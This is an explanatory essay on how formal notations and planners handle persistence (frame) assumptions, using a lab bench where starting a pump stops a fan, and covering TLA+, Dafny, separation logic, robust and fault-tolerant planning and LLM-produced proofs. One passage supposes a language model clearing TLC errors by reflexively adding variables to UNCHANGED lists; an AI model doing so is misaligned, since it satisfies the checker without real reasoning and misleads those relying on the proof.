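Under certain assumptions, an effect that never appears in a learner's data is guaranteed not to matter. In 2017 the computer scientists Roni Stern and Brendan Juba used this idea to develop *safe action-model learning*, which learns operators from records of the complete state before and after each action. The method guarantees that every plan that works in the learned model also works in reality.

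The learner applies two rules to each action:

- Every fluent value that was present before all the recorded trials becomes a precondition.
- Every change that occurred in any trial becomes an effect.

Suppose that in every trial so far, the robot started the pump with the fan off. The learner has not learned that the pump stops the fan, but it has made "the fan is off" a precondition for starting the pump. The dangerous plan starts the pump with the fan running, so the learned model rejects it. If the robot later starts the pump with the fan running, the fan stops and the learner adds that effect to the model, which then predicts the danger.

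The same reasoning covers any effect the learner has missed. Suppose an action always leaves a fluent false, but in the learner's training trials it never changed that fluent from true to false. The fluent must have been false before every trial, so the learned operator requires it to be false beforehand. The missing effect therefore makes no difference whenever the model permits the action. The computed states match the real ones, so the guarantee extends to a safety specification that must hold throughout the plan.

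However, the learner may reject plans that would have worked, because after only a few trials its preconditions still include many irrelevant facts, such as the flask being shut. Stern and Juba analysed how many example plans the learner needs before it is unlikely to fail on a solvable problem of a familiar kind, and found that the number grows manageably.

However, the guarantee assumes that the real actions have STRIPS form, meaning they have the same effects every time and leave everything else unchanged. The learner relies on this assumption when it infers from one observation that the fan always survives the pump.

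That conclusion is wrong on the bench where only the addition of a heater overloads the circuit. Suppose the model now includes the heater, and the learner sees two trials of starting the pump before planning for a new situation:

| | Heater | Fan before | Fan after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | off | on | on |
| Second trial | on | off | off |
| New situation, in the learned model | on | on | on |
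| New situation, in reality | on | on | **off** |

The fan was on in one trial and off in the other, so its state is not a precondition, and neither is the heater's. The fan did not change during either trial, so the learner lists no effect on it. The learner then wrongly predicts that the fan will keep running when the heater is on, because neither trial had both on.

An outside event during a trial can mislead the learner too. If a colleague switched on the fan just as the pump started, the learner would record that starting the pump switches on the fan.

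In 2024 Argaman Mordoch, Enrico Scala, Stern and Juba extended the method to actions whose effects depend on conditions, such as whether the heater is on. They proved that the number of trials needed to learn a useful safe model of these actions can grow exponentially with the number of fluents that might matter. Twenty such fluents already have more than a million combinations. Learning becomes practical if the engineer can assume that each effect depends on only a few fluents.

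If the model omits the heater, conflicting results from the same recorded state could at least reveal the omission, provided someone switched the heater on during the trials.

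## How can the premise be written down?

No line of the pump's STRIPS operator states that the fan keeps running. Other notations require the author to write something about the fluents that an action does not change. They differ mainly in what the author has to write and in what happens when the author forgets to write it.

### Naming what stays the same

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport designed TLA+, a language for specifying systems in which many things happen at once. An action in TLA+ is a formula about two states, the one before and the one after, with a prime to mark values in the state after. An engineer would define the pump action like this:

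SwitchOnPump ≜ pumpOn′ = TRUE ∧ UNCHANGED ⟨fanOn, flaskOpen⟩

UNCHANGED fanOn is shorthand for fanOn′ = fanOn. The second half of the definition is therefore a pair of frame axioms. One of them is the false claim about the fan, which an electrician who reads the line can object to.

TLA+ has no inertia default, so an engineer who is unsure about the wiring can remove fanOn from the UNCHANGED list and write fanOn′ ∈ {TRUE, FALSE} instead. TLC, the standard program for checking TLA+ specifications, then tries both values and prints a sequence of states that ends with the flask open and the fan off. The engineer could not express this doubt in the simple version of STRIPS.

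The other STRIPS assumption, that nothing happens except the planned actions, also becomes visible. The engineer lists everything that can happen:

Next ≜ SwitchOnFan ∨ SwitchOnPump ∨ OpenFlask

The full specification requires every step either to be one of these actions or to leave all three variables as they were. (It would also need a counter to keep the actions in order.) An auditor can see at a glance that the list does not include a colleague at the wall switch. Adding one takes a single line:

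ColleagueStopsFan ≜ fanOn′ = FALSE ∧ UNCHANGED ⟨pumpOn, flaskOpen⟩

The drawback is length, since the warehouse modeller again has to state 99,500 persistence claims. TLA+ users shorten the lists by naming groups of variables. The published specification of Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data consistent across several computers, has groups such as serverVars and logVars, so a short line can cover many variables. An electrician who would cross out "UNCHANGED fanOn" might miss the same claim in "UNCHANGED benchVars", because the group name doesn't show which variables it covers.

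### Naming what may change

Programmers have the same problem when they specify a procedure by what must be true before and after it runs. If the only requirement on the pump procedure is that the pump is on afterwards, a procedure that also stops the fan and opens the flask would still meet the specification. Adding "and nothing else changes" to each procedure would rule this out, but Alexander Borgida, John Mylopoulos and Raymond Reiter showed in 1995 that it makes specifications long and hard to revise, especially when one procedure inherits its specification from another.

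Suppose the engineer specifies a general procedure for switching on any device and includes the condition that nothing else changes. The pump's procedure inherits this condition. If the engineer later learns about the circuit and adds the condition that the fan stops, no execution can satisfy both conditions.

Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter proposed explanation closure instead. The person writing the specification states what each procedure achieves and separately lists the procedures that may change each variable. The engineer can record the fault by adding the pump's effect to its procedure and the pump's name to the list for fanOn. But whoever writes a new procedure must update the list for every variable it changes, which is awkward when different people write different parts of a program.

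Two widely used notations attach the information to the procedure. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and the Java Modeling Language (JML) is a notation for annotating Java programs. In both, the author can write a *modifies clause*, a frame condition that lists what a procedure may change. If the pump and the fan are separate objects, the Dafny version is:

method SwitchOnPump(pump: Device) modifies pump ensures pump.on

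The JML annotation, with the bench's fluents as variables, is similar:

//@ modifies pumpOn; ensures pumpOn;

Neither line mentions the fan. The persistence claim follows from what the list leaves out, much as in STRIPS, so an auditor gets less help than from TLA+. But a verifier can check the clause against the program. If the code for SwitchOnPump sets fan.on to false, Dafny rejects it. Once the code passes this check, callers can rely on fan.on keeping its value, provided Dafny can establish that the fan and the pump are different objects.

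However, fan.on is only a record in the computer's memory. The code that starts the pump sends a signal to a switch, and none of it refers to the circuit. The record can therefore stay true, as Dafny proved it would, after the fan has stopped. The engineer could instead have the method represent the physical pump, by declaring it as external code that Dafny cannot inspect. Dafny would then accept the modifies clause without proof. Its audit command lists external procedures with such unproved guarantees, so an auditor can see which ones to check.

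### Declaring inertia one fluent at a time

Enrico Giunchiglia and Vladimir Lifschitz introduced the action language C in 1998, and a later extension, C+, added fluents with more than two values, such as the speed of a fan. Both languages require every fact in the next state to have a cause. Staying the same counts as a cause only if the modeller includes a law to that effect:

caused fanOn if fanOn after fanOn

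This means that if the fan is on both before and after an action, its being on before is enough to explain its being on after. A matching law covers a fan that stays off. Modellers usually abbreviate the two laws as "inertial fanOn, ¬fanOn", and write the pump's effect as "switchOnPump causes pumpOn".

Other causes can override the inertia law without contradiction. If the engineer adds "caused ¬fanOn if pumpOn", then starting the pump stops the fan, and nobody has to derive a new axiom. If the engineer only suspects that the wiring has this effect, "switchOnPump may cause ¬fanOn" allows the fan either to stop or to keep running.

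The modeller declares inertia separately for each fluent and can leave it out where it would be wrong. For a door that a spring pulls shut, the model could instead include a law that the door is shut unless something holds it open. The bench's stopper, which slowly works loose, might also need different treatment.

The declarations are less specific than frame axioms. Three declarations, one for each of the bench's fluents, replace all six persistence claims. Someone reading "inertial fanOn" correctly learns that the fan tends to stay as it is. But the declaration doesn't mention the pump, so an electrician reading it has no particular reason to think of the circuit.

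### When the author forgets a line

Leaving out a line has very different results in these notations. The table shows what each model then implies about a running fan when the pump starts.

| Notation | Line the author leaves out | What the model implies about the fan |
|---|---|---|
| STRIPS | There is no such line | It keeps running |
| TLA+ | UNCHANGED fanOn | It could have any value, even the number 17, because TLA+ has no types |
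| Dafny | modifies pump | It keeps running, but so does everything else, and Dafny rejects code that changes the pump's record |
| JML | modifies pumpOn | It may have stopped, because under the usual default the procedure may change anything |
| C | inertial fanOn | There is no next state, because neither value of fanOn has a cause |

In TLA+ and JML, an author who forgets the line cannot prove that the fan keeps running, so the safety proof fails and somebody has to find out why. In C, the omission can be dangerous. If the model has no next state after the pump starts, there is no way to complete the plan, so it is vacuously true that every way of completing it is safe. A verifier for C therefore also has to check that the robot can carry out the plan.

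A helpful error message can defeat the purpose of making people write down the claim that a variable keeps its value. When a TLA+ action leaves a variable's next value unspecified, TLC stops and names the variable. The quickest way to clear the error is to add that variable to the UNCHANGED list, which takes a few seconds and doesn't require thinking about whether the wiring keeps the value unchanged. A language model that writes specifications and reads the error messages could do this thousands of times and produce a specification in which every persistence claim is explicit but nobody has considered any of them.

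### When non-interference is a theorem

*Separation logic* lets researchers prove persistence claims about programs that use memory, instead of assuming them. John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed it around 2000 to reason about pointers, the variables that made effects so hard to list in Lin's example of a large C program.

Suppose the bench's controller records whether the pump is on in memory cell *p*, and whether the fan is on in cell *f*. The formula p ↦ 0 describes a piece of memory that consists of the single cell *p*, with the value 0 in it. A short proof establishes what happens when the program writes 1 to that cell:

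{p ↦ 0} [p] := 1 {p ↦ 1}

The formula on the left describes the memory before the command and the formula on the right the memory after it. The *frame rule* lets the verifier add any separate piece of memory, R, to both sides:

from {P} C {Q}, infer {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}

The symbol ∗ means that the memory divides into two parts with no cells in common, one fitting each description. (The rule also requires that the command does not reassign any program variable that R mentions.) If R is f ↦ 1, the result is:

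{p ↦ 0 ∗ f ↦ 1} [p] := 1 {p ↦ 1 ∗ f ↦ 1}

The fan's record keeps its value, and this follows from the first proof without a further assumption. In separation logic, proving {P} C {Q} includes proving that the command touches no cells outside the memory that P describes, except any it newly allocates. If the command tried to write to *f*, it would fail in a memory where *p* is the only cell, and the first proof would not have gone through. The command therefore leaves *f* unchanged in any larger memory that contains it.

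The cells that a command needs are its *footprint*. The ∗ is needed because it requires separate cells, whereas an ordinary "and" would allow two pointers to refer to the same cell.

The frame rule still depends on a model of memory, and Rowhammer violates that model by changing cells outside the program's footprint. But given that model, persistence follows from what the program does, and an author who forgets that the program also writes to *f* cannot complete the first proof.

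In the logic, a program that reaches outside its declared footprint fails, but a physical pump can still start when it draws on a circuit missing from its description. An engineer could borrow the idea by treating the circuit as a resource that only one device can hold. A running fan would hold the circuit and starting the pump would require it, so the verifier could not apply the pump's description while the fan was running. That would expose the fault, but only because the engineer had already put the circuit into the model.

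### Printing the claims that a plan needs

An auditor checking one plan doesn't need every persistence claim in the model, and some planners already record most of what the auditor needs. *Systematic Nonlinear Planning* (McAllester and Rosenblatt, 1991) presents a STRIPS planning algorithm based on Austin Tate's earlier planner NONLIN. Planners of this kind leave the order of actions open for as long as possible, so they have to keep track of which facts later actions must not disturb.

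They do this with *causal links*, each of which records a fact, the action that supplies it and the action that uses it. Linköping University's lecture slides *The Partial Order Causal Link Search Space* (2019) require the fact to remain true from the end of the supplying action to the beginning of the using action. The slides also add an artificial first action whose effects are the facts in the initial state, so that every fact has a supplier.

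Most current planners search in other ways, but a program can recover the links from any finished plan:

1. Add the artificial first action, and an artificial last action whose preconditions are the goal and any safety requirement on the final state.
2. For each precondition of each action, find the latest earlier action that made it true.
3. Record the link, and list every action that takes place between the two.

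For the bench, suppose that the goal is to have the pump running and the flask open. The engineer makes fanOn a precondition of opening the flask and also requires it at the end, because the flask is still open then. The program prints four links:

| Fact | Supplied by | Used by | Actions in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| fanOn | Switch on the fan | Open the flask | **Switch on the pump** |
| fanOn | Switch on the fan | End of the plan | **Switch on the pump**, open the flask |
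| pumpOn | Switch on the pump | End of the plan | Open the flask |
| flaskOpen | Open the flask | End of the plan | None |

The first link adds nothing to the second, so the table contains three different persistence claims. Two concern the fan, and these are the two out of six that the safety proof needs. The third, that the pump keeps running while the robot opens the flask, matters only for getting the job done. The program could print the false claim in words an electrician would understand: "The fan must keep running while the robot switches on the pump."

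The planner would not flag it. The tutorial *Protecting Unsafe Links* defines a link as unsafe if some effect in the plan could interfere with its condition. The planner checks the operators for such effects, and the pump's operator doesn't list one. The printed table is useful because a person can compare it with what they know about the bench.

If the engineer then adds fanOn to the pump's delete list, the link becomes unsafe, and the planner can try to protect it by changing the order. Since the link lasts until the end of the plan, the pump can't start after it and must start before the fan. In that order, the overloaded circuit might keep the fan from starting, so this correction could replace a false persistence claim with a false effect.

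Causal links also show how long a fact must stay true, which a list of actions and fluents does not. The second link covers the whole time from when the fan starts until the plan ends, including any pauses. If a colleague switches off the fan between two actions, the link breaks, even though no action in the plan stopped the fan. An engineer can therefore use the same table to see which facts to monitor while the robot works, and for how long.

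### Proofs that come with a stated scope

Writing out assumptions has become more urgent because AI has made proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Claude started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see if it crashes. It turned 239 of these tests into theorems, and the proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs.

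Each theorem implies that the test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, under certain conditions:

- The program has a single thread and contains all its library code.
- It runs on a modelled RISC-V processor with modelled Linux behaviour.
- It has a fixed memory budget.
- Its input is smaller than 64 megabytes.

The condition about threads excludes interference from other parts of the same program. A *thread* is a sequence of instructions, and a program with several threads runs them at the same time on shared memory. Suppose one thread checks that a message is at most 100 bytes long and then copies it into a space of 100 bytes. If another thread changes the recorded length to 5,000 between the check and the copy, the first thread writes far past the end of the space. A proof that the copy is safe depends on the persistence claim that the length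 stays the same between the check and the copy. With a single thread, no other part of the program can run between them and change the length.

This is the software version of the assumption that the robot is alone in the laboratory. It doesn't exclude everything outside the program. Another program with the right permissions might still write to the same memory, or a faulty memory chip might flip a bit. The limit on input size restricts which runs the theorem covers and has nothing to do with interference.

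Similar work by the security companies Zellic and V12 explicitly assumes that nothing outside interferes with the running program. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes the proof, which covers a complete Linux program for the x86 processors found in most PCs and servers. The proof's other assumptions include that the processor matches the one on the development machine and that the operating system doesn't refuse certain requests for memory. The theorem also allows the program to crash during startup, before its main code begins, but restricts what the program may do in that case.

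Because both groups published their conditions, a user can compare them with an actual computer. Leip notes that Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, not RISC-V, and load the standard C library separately. Someone who runs one of the 123 libraries inside a web server with many threads can also see that the theorem doesn't cover that use, though the library may well be safe there.

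### Does a world model make its assumptions explicit?

Dalrymple and colleagues write that any safety strategy rests on assumptions, and that a world model "simply makes these assumptions explicit". How far this is true depends on the notation. The claim that the pump leaves the fan's state unchanged is explicit in TLA+, but in Dafny and JML a reader has to infer it from what the modifies clause omits. In C it follows from a general law about the fan, and in STRIPS no line of the model corresponds to it.

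Some world models would be less explicit than STRIPS. Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible models by how much safety they would provide. A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read ranks near the bottom. It might predict that the fan keeps running, but it would contain no written rule for an electrician to find. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher. The researchers expect that models written by hand would give people the best understanding of the assumptions, but doubt that anyone could write adequate ones for systems as complex as the world economy.

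An engineer who requires the model to cover every relevant effect could also state that as a premise: "This model contains every effect that matters for safety." The premise is explicit, and it is false for the bench. It even covers the damper that vibration shakes shut, which no UNCHANGED list could mention because the model has no variable for it. But to dispute the premise, an auditor has to think of a missing effect unaided. "Switching on the pump leaves the fan running" covers much less, but it names the two devices, so a knowledgeable reader will think about what connects them. A careful engineer would probably want both premises.

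Some evidence suggests that stating assumptions helps people find false ones. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) starts from a report by Boris Cherny, who leads the coding tool Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny had Claude Opus 5.5 use the proof language Lean, and sometimes TLA+, to formalise the code of a software kit for building AI agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes for bugs and race conditions. A *race condition* is a fault in which the result depends on which of several simultaneous operations happens first, often because one changes something that another relies on staying the same.

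Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, say this success came partly because formalising code forces people and AI systems to reason explicitly about assumptions. But they add that such a run doesn't show that the code is correct. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification, model and assumptions.

Andrew Dickson, a critic of formal verification as a route to AI safety, doubts that anyone can choose the premises well enough where it matters most. Dickson mainly objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and engineers have no complete set of symbolic rules for the physical world. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to check that its landing software was free of certain internal faults, but this did not guarantee a successful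 landing. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounted for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, roughly half of which have failed. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. Dickson claims that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. One reader replied that the proposals address narrower questions, such as whether someone is using a DNA synthesiser to make something harmful. A narrower question needs a less detailed model, but someone still has to decide which details are safe to leave out.

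The bench has just three fluents, which suggests that complexity is only part of the problem. Explicit persistence claims would probably have helped there, because any electrician could have predicted the fault and the only difficulty was getting that knowledge to the right person. With a new virus, however, an auditor could read a complete list of claims about what it leaves unchanged in the body and have no way to tell which are false.

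Dalrymple and colleagues also reply to sceptics that if nobody can build a sufficiently accurate world model, then presumably no method can ensure safety. This seems too quick, because testing also rests on assumptions, but they can be different ones. An engineer who starts the pump once with the fan running, and watches, will discover the fault without knowing anything about the circuit. However, a test in winter would miss the vapour detector that a good model would include. Testing and modelling can therefore each catch what the other misses, even if neither ensures safety alone.

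Ammann wants Britain's Safeguarded AI programme to produce auditing tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The tools would also help people state assumptions when the relevant knowledge is unspoken or divided among several parties, as it is between the engineer and the electrician. A program that printed causal links would help with both, because it would reduce a large model to a few claims and make it easier to send each one to somebody who might be able to correct it.

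As part of the programme's planned infrastructure, Ammann describes a database that accepts a theorem only with a proof, so that everything stored in it is true given the proof checker and its axioms. Such auditing would therefore have to cover the axioms. If one of them is that switching on the pump leaves fanOn unchanged, the database will correctly accept the theorem that the plan is safe. If a chemist who knows nothing about the wiring audits the axioms and approves them all, the fan will still stop when the pump starts, just as it would if the axiom were unwritten. But because the axiom is written down, an electrician who reads the file later will have a specific line to dispute.

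## How far can the premise be weakened before the proof says nothing?

An electrician who reads "switching on the pump leaves fanOn unchanged" may not know whether it is true, because they may not know whether the circuit can run both motors. The engineer can then replace the claim with a weaker one that is more likely to be true and check whether the plan still passes. Each weakening gives the verifier more cases to check, so fewer plans pass, and if the engineer weakens the claim too far, no useful plan will pass.

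### When nothing persists

If the engineer drops all six persistence claims, any fluent an action does not list may have either value afterwards. The only facts left after each action are the ones it establishes.

| After this step | What the model still implies | States it allows | Allowed states with the flask open and the fan off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | All three fluents are false | 1 | 0 |
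| Switch on the fan | The fan is on | 4 | 0 |
| Switch on the pump | The pump is on | 4 | 1 |
| Open the flask | The flask is open | 4 | 2 |

The verifier already rejects the plan at the step where the pump starts, because the fan might have stopped and the flask might have come open by itself. It would reject every plan that opens the flask, since opening the flask doesn't make the fan run. A robot restricted to verified plans could only switch on the fan.

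In general, the safety specification must now follow from the add and delete lists of the latest action and whatever holds in every state of the model. Hardware that released the flask from its clamp only while air was flowing through the duct would help a little. Opening the flask would then establish both that it was open and that air was flowing, but neither fact would follow from the model after the next action.

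There are many possible premises between this extreme and full inertia. The engineer can keep or drop each of the six claims separately, which gives 64 combinations, and the safety proof works only in the 16 that keep both claims about the fan. The difficult cases are those in which the engineer doubts one of these two claims but doesn't want to drop it completely.

### Effects that might be real

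Modellers who cannot supply a complete model often know where its gaps are. Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2011), in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, let them mark those places. Besides its usual lists, each STRIPS action gets a list of possible preconditions, a list of facts it might add and a list of facts it might delete. Any mark may turn out to be real or not, so K marks define 2^K complete models, called *completions*. One of these is assumed to be the real one. The *robustness* of a plan π is the total probability of the completions in which it works:

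R(π) = Σ Pr(D), summed over every completion D in which π reaches the goal

The modeller can give each mark a probability. The default of 1/2 makes all completions equally likely, so robustness is then the share of completions in which the plan succeeds.

In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a plan has two actions and three marks, and so eight completions. One action achieves the goal but might need a precondition that happens to be false. The other might also achieve the goal. The third mark doesn't affect whether this plan succeeds. The plan fails only if the precondition is real and the backup effect is not, which happens in two of the eight completions, so its robustness is 3/4. If the modeller is 90% sure that the precondition is real, robustness falls to 0.55.

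These figures depend on a rule that an action whose precondition is false does nothing and the plan continues. Nguyen and colleagues adopted it so that adding backup actions could make a plan more robust. Under the usual rule, a failed action ends the plan, so the same plan would succeed in only four of the eight completions, and its robustness with the 90% estimate would be 0.1. The rule Nguyen and colleagues adopted is another inertia default, and it may be false of a real robot, because a gripper that cannot lift a heavy ball might still knock it off the table.

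On the bench, the engineer can mark fanOn as a possible delete effect of starting the pump. That gives two completions, and the original plan is safe in one of them. A planner looking for a more robust plan will find one in which the robot starts the pump first, then switches on the fan and opens the flask. The possible delete effect does no harm here, because the fan is not yet running when the pump starts. This plan is safe in both completions, so its robustness is 1.

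On the real bench, this order can still fail because the fan may not start while the pump is running. The engineer marked one consequence of the overloaded circuit, but the model still lacks the constraint that the fan and the pump cannot run together. The mark may even have made things worse, because it led the planner to replace a plan whose risk was in the model with one whose risk was not.

The engineer could go further and mark "the pump is off" as a possible precondition of switching on the fan, which would give four completions. The table also includes a plan in which the robot presses the fan's switch a second time, after starting the pump.

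| Does starting the pump stop the fan? | Must the pump be off for the fan to start? | Fan, pump, flask | Pump, fan, flask | Fan, pump, fan again, flask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | safe | safe | safe |
| No | Yes | safe | unsafe | safe |
| Yes | No | unsafe | safe | safe |
| Yes | Yes | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| **Robustness** | | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

Both marks concern the same circuit, so the answer to both questions is no if it can carry the two motors and yes if it cannot. The middle two rows, where the answers differ, describe benches that probably don't exist. Pressing the switch twice improves robustness only if those rows are counted. Without them, each of the three plans has a robustness of 1/2. Nguyen and colleagues treat the marks as independent, though they point out that marks can be correlated and that their method could be adapted to allow for this.

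Independence is more reasonable in one of the test problems, where robots from several manufacturers load heavy containers. Each manufacturer's robots have a 0.7 chance of being unable to load them, and robots from the same manufacturer all succeed or all fail. With *k* manufacturers, the chance that at least one can do the job is 1 − 0.7^k, which is 0.3 for one manufacturer and 0.83 for five. Plans that used this redundancy were longer. With five manufacturers available, raising the required robustness from 0.3 to 0.4 lengthened the plan from 48 actions to 66.

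A possible effect is a fixed but unknown fact, so trying the same action again gives the same result. If the robot starts the pump once while the fan is running and the fan keeps running, every completion in which the pump stops the fan is permanently ruled out. That conclusion would be wrong on the bench where the circuit overloads only when a heater is added, because the pump's effect there depends on something the model omits, and none of the completions describes this dependence.

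*A Heuristic Approach to Planning with Incomplete STRIPS Action Models* shows that computing a plan's robustness is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest counting problems, such as counting all the ways to make a logical formula true. Its planner, PISA, therefore works with lower and upper bounds. (A journal article on the approach followed: Nguyen (2017), *Robust planning with incomplete domain models*.)

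An engineer who wants a plan to be safe in every completion can often avoid the counting. If every precondition and requirement is that some fact be true, as in plain STRIPS, the worst completion is the one in which every possible precondition and delete effect is real and no possible add effect is. A plan that works there works in all the others, so with 20 marks, one check replaces more than a million.

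### A budget for failures

To mark possible effects, the engineer has to guess where the model is wrong. With a fault budget, the engineer sets only how many things may go wrong during the plan and does not have to say which.

In *Fault Tolerant Planning*, Jensen, Veloso and Bryant (2004) observe that no action is certain to succeed but failures are infrequent. Each action in their model has one primary effect, which is what normally happens, and some secondary effects, which are the ways it can fail. The planner adds a fault counter to the state, and each secondary effect raises it by one. Once the counter reaches *n*, the model allows no more failures. A plan is *n-fault tolerant* if every execution with at most *n* faults eventually reaches the goal. Jensen and colleagues compare this to a two-engine aircraft, which can survive the loss of one engine but perhaps not of both.

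Domshlak (2013), in a paper also called *Fault Tolerant Planning*, generalises the counter by assigning a number of faults to each possible outcome. A *κ-plan* must reach the goal in every execution whose faults add up to κ or less. In Domshlak's example, a robot drives on roads where it might get a flat tyre. If κ is 0, it takes no spare. If κ is 1, it picks up a spare on the way, and if κ is 2, it detours to collect both available spares before driving on the dangerous roads. If each action has a single normal outcome, finding such plans is no harder in the worst case than classical planning. Planning for an unlimited number of failures is thought to be harder.

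The engineer can adapt this scheme to persistence claims by counting one fault for each change in a fluent that the action does not list. Starting the pump then counts as zero faults if only pumpOn changes, one if the fan also stops, and two if the flask comes open as well. The plan is safe with budget *k* if every execution with at most *k* faults in total satisfies the specification throughout. A budget of zero is the ordinary inertia default. A budget of six allows all six claims in the bench's plan to fail, so nothing has to persist.

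The original plan fails with a budget of one fault, because that fault might be that the fan stops. Two of the six possible single faults make the plan unsafe, and they are failures of the two claims that the proof needs. If the safety of any fixed plan depends on a particular persistence claim, the failure of that claim alone can defeat the plan. A plan can therefore tolerate one fault only if every claim has a backup.

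Suppose the engineer installs a second fan and requires at least one fan to be running whenever the flask is open. If the robot switches on both fans before it starts the pump, no single fault can leave the open flask without extraction. In experiments that included models of real systems, Jensen and colleagues similarly observed that whether a fault-tolerant plan existed was related to how much redundancy the system had.

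The second fan makes the real bench safer if it has its own circuit, because it keeps running when the first fan stops. But if both fans share the pump's circuit, starting the pump stops both. This is two faults in the model, so a proof for one fault does not cover it. A single cause can exceed a budget of false claims by making many claims false at once.

Many fault budgets do not cover persistence claims. *Action-Failure Resilient Planning*, by Aineto, Gaudenzi and colleagues, calls a plan *K-resilient* if the goal can still be reached after up to K actions fail, without retrying any of them. It assumes that a failed action leaves the state unchanged, as when a vehicle finds a road blocked, stays where it is and takes another route. This covers listed effects that don't happen, but it relies on inertia for everything else. A plan resilient to five such failures would still not protect against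 the pump stopping the fan.

Goals and safety specifications also differ in how much time they allow for recovery. Under the definition from Jensen and colleagues, a plan may run into trouble as long as it eventually reaches the goal, but the bench's specification has to hold at every step. If the fan stops while the flask is open, the robot has violated the specification before it can respond.

The number of cases to check grows quickly as more persistence claims are allowed to fail. The 20-step plan in the warehouse model involves 19,900 of these claims, so there are about 198 million ways for at most two of them to fail. If only 40 of the claims can affect safety, the number falls to 821.

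### Limits on what others may do

A fault budget allows a few changes of any kind. The computer scientist Cliff Jones's 1983 method for programs that run at the same time and share data instead uses a *rely condition*, which specifies the kinds of change a program's surroundings may make and allows any number of them.

Formally, a rely condition R is a relation between the state σ before an outside change and the state σ′ after it. A fact *p* is *stable* under R if no permitted change can make it false:

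p(σ) ∧ R(σ, σ′) → p(σ′)

If no single permitted change can make *p* false, no sequence of them can. Each fact that the proof carries from one step to the next must be stable. The Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory Stability* gives a machine-checked definition of stability for Isabelle. The premise about outside events is therefore a formula that the proof checker can use, whereas the engineer makes Reiter's completeness assumption outside the logic.

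The method also affects what can be proved about a program's result. Suppose several processes search for prime numbers by removing multiples from a shared list, and one of them removes 12. If it ran alone, we could prove that the list afterwards was the old list without 12. With other processes running, that claim could be false by the time anyone checked it. But if the rely condition is that the others only ever remove numbers, the weaker claim that 12 is no longer on the list is stable.

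In the bench example, the engineer can use a rely condition to describe how the colleague might interfere between the robot's actions. The table shows four possibilities and leaves out the problem with the circuit.

| What the colleague may do | Is "the fan is on" stable? | Is the safety specification stable? | Does the proof work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anything except switch off the fan or open the flask | Yes | Yes | Yes |
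| Anything except open the flask, but switch off the fan only while the flask is shut | No | Yes | No |
| Anything | No | No | No |

The premise in the second row is much weaker than the one in the first, but it supports the same proof. The colleague can start and stop the pump, switch on the fan or shut the flask without affecting safety.

In the third row, nothing the colleague does can violate the specification directly, but the plan is still unsafe. The colleague might see that the flask is shut and switch off the fan just before the robot opens the flask. The robot could check the fan first, but the colleague might act between the check and the opening. A padlock on the wall switch would solve the problem by making the premise in the second row true.

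Jones paired each rely condition with a *guarantee condition*, which limits the changes the program itself may make. When two programs run together, each one's guarantee has to satisfy the other's rely condition. If the colleague is another robot, the engineer can prove, rather than assume, that its program never switches off the fan. With a human colleague, the rely condition has to become a laboratory rule, and the proof depends on people following it.

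Rely conditions are meant for outside interference, and the pump's effect on the fan comes from the robot's own action. The engineer could still treat the wiring as part of the surroundings, with a rely condition that allows it to stop the fan at any moment while another motor is running. Once the pump has started, the assertion that the fan is on is no longer stable, whichever motor the robot switched on first, so the verifier correctly rejects both orders. Unlike the mark for a possible effect, this rely condition covers the whole constraint, but the engineer has to know enough about circuits to write it.

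### Persistence only under a guard

A robot can also assume persistence only in circumstances where it is reasonable, and look at the world in all the others. De Giacomo and Levesque developed this idea in 1999 by adding a condition, called a *guard*, to Reiter's successor-state axiom for a fluent F:

guard(a, s) → [F(do(a, s)) ↔ γ(a, s)]

Here γ stands for the usual right-hand side, which gives the conditions for F to be true after action *a*. When the guard is false, the axiom implies nothing about F. A second kind of axiom connects the fluent with a sensor, and has its own guard:

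guard(s) → [F(s) ↔ ρ(s)]

Here ρ is a formula about sensor readings. In the door example, the guard for persistence is that the robot is alone in the building, and the guard for the sensor is that the robot is standing in front of the door.

The two kinds of axiom can work together. Suppose a robot's thermometer measures the temperature wherever the robot is, and the indoor temperature stays constant while the climate control is on. The robot can read the thermometer indoors, go outside, and still know the indoor temperature, provided it knows the climate control has stayed on. De Giacomo and Levesque call a history of actions and readings *just-in-time* for a question if it contains enough information of this kind to settle every fluent in the question. They prove that their method answers such questions correctly, as long as the guards do not depend on each other in a circle.

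For the fan, the engineer might write this guard:

a = openFlask ∨ (a ≠ switchOnPump ∧ ¬pumpOn(s))

The successor-state axiom for fanOn then applies when the robot opens the flask, or when the pump is off and the robot does not start it. If the robot starts the pump, or switches on the fan while the pump is running, the model implies nothing about the fan afterwards. This holds even when the robot switches on the fan, because the guard suspends the listed effect as well as the persistence claim. So the plan fails verification whichever motor the robot starts first.

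A plan that includes a sensor reading can pass. After the robot starts both motors, it checks an airflow sensor in the duct. It opens the flask if air is flowing and stops otherwise. On the real bench, the robot finds no airflow and stops with the flask shut, which leaves the job undone but the room free of fumes.

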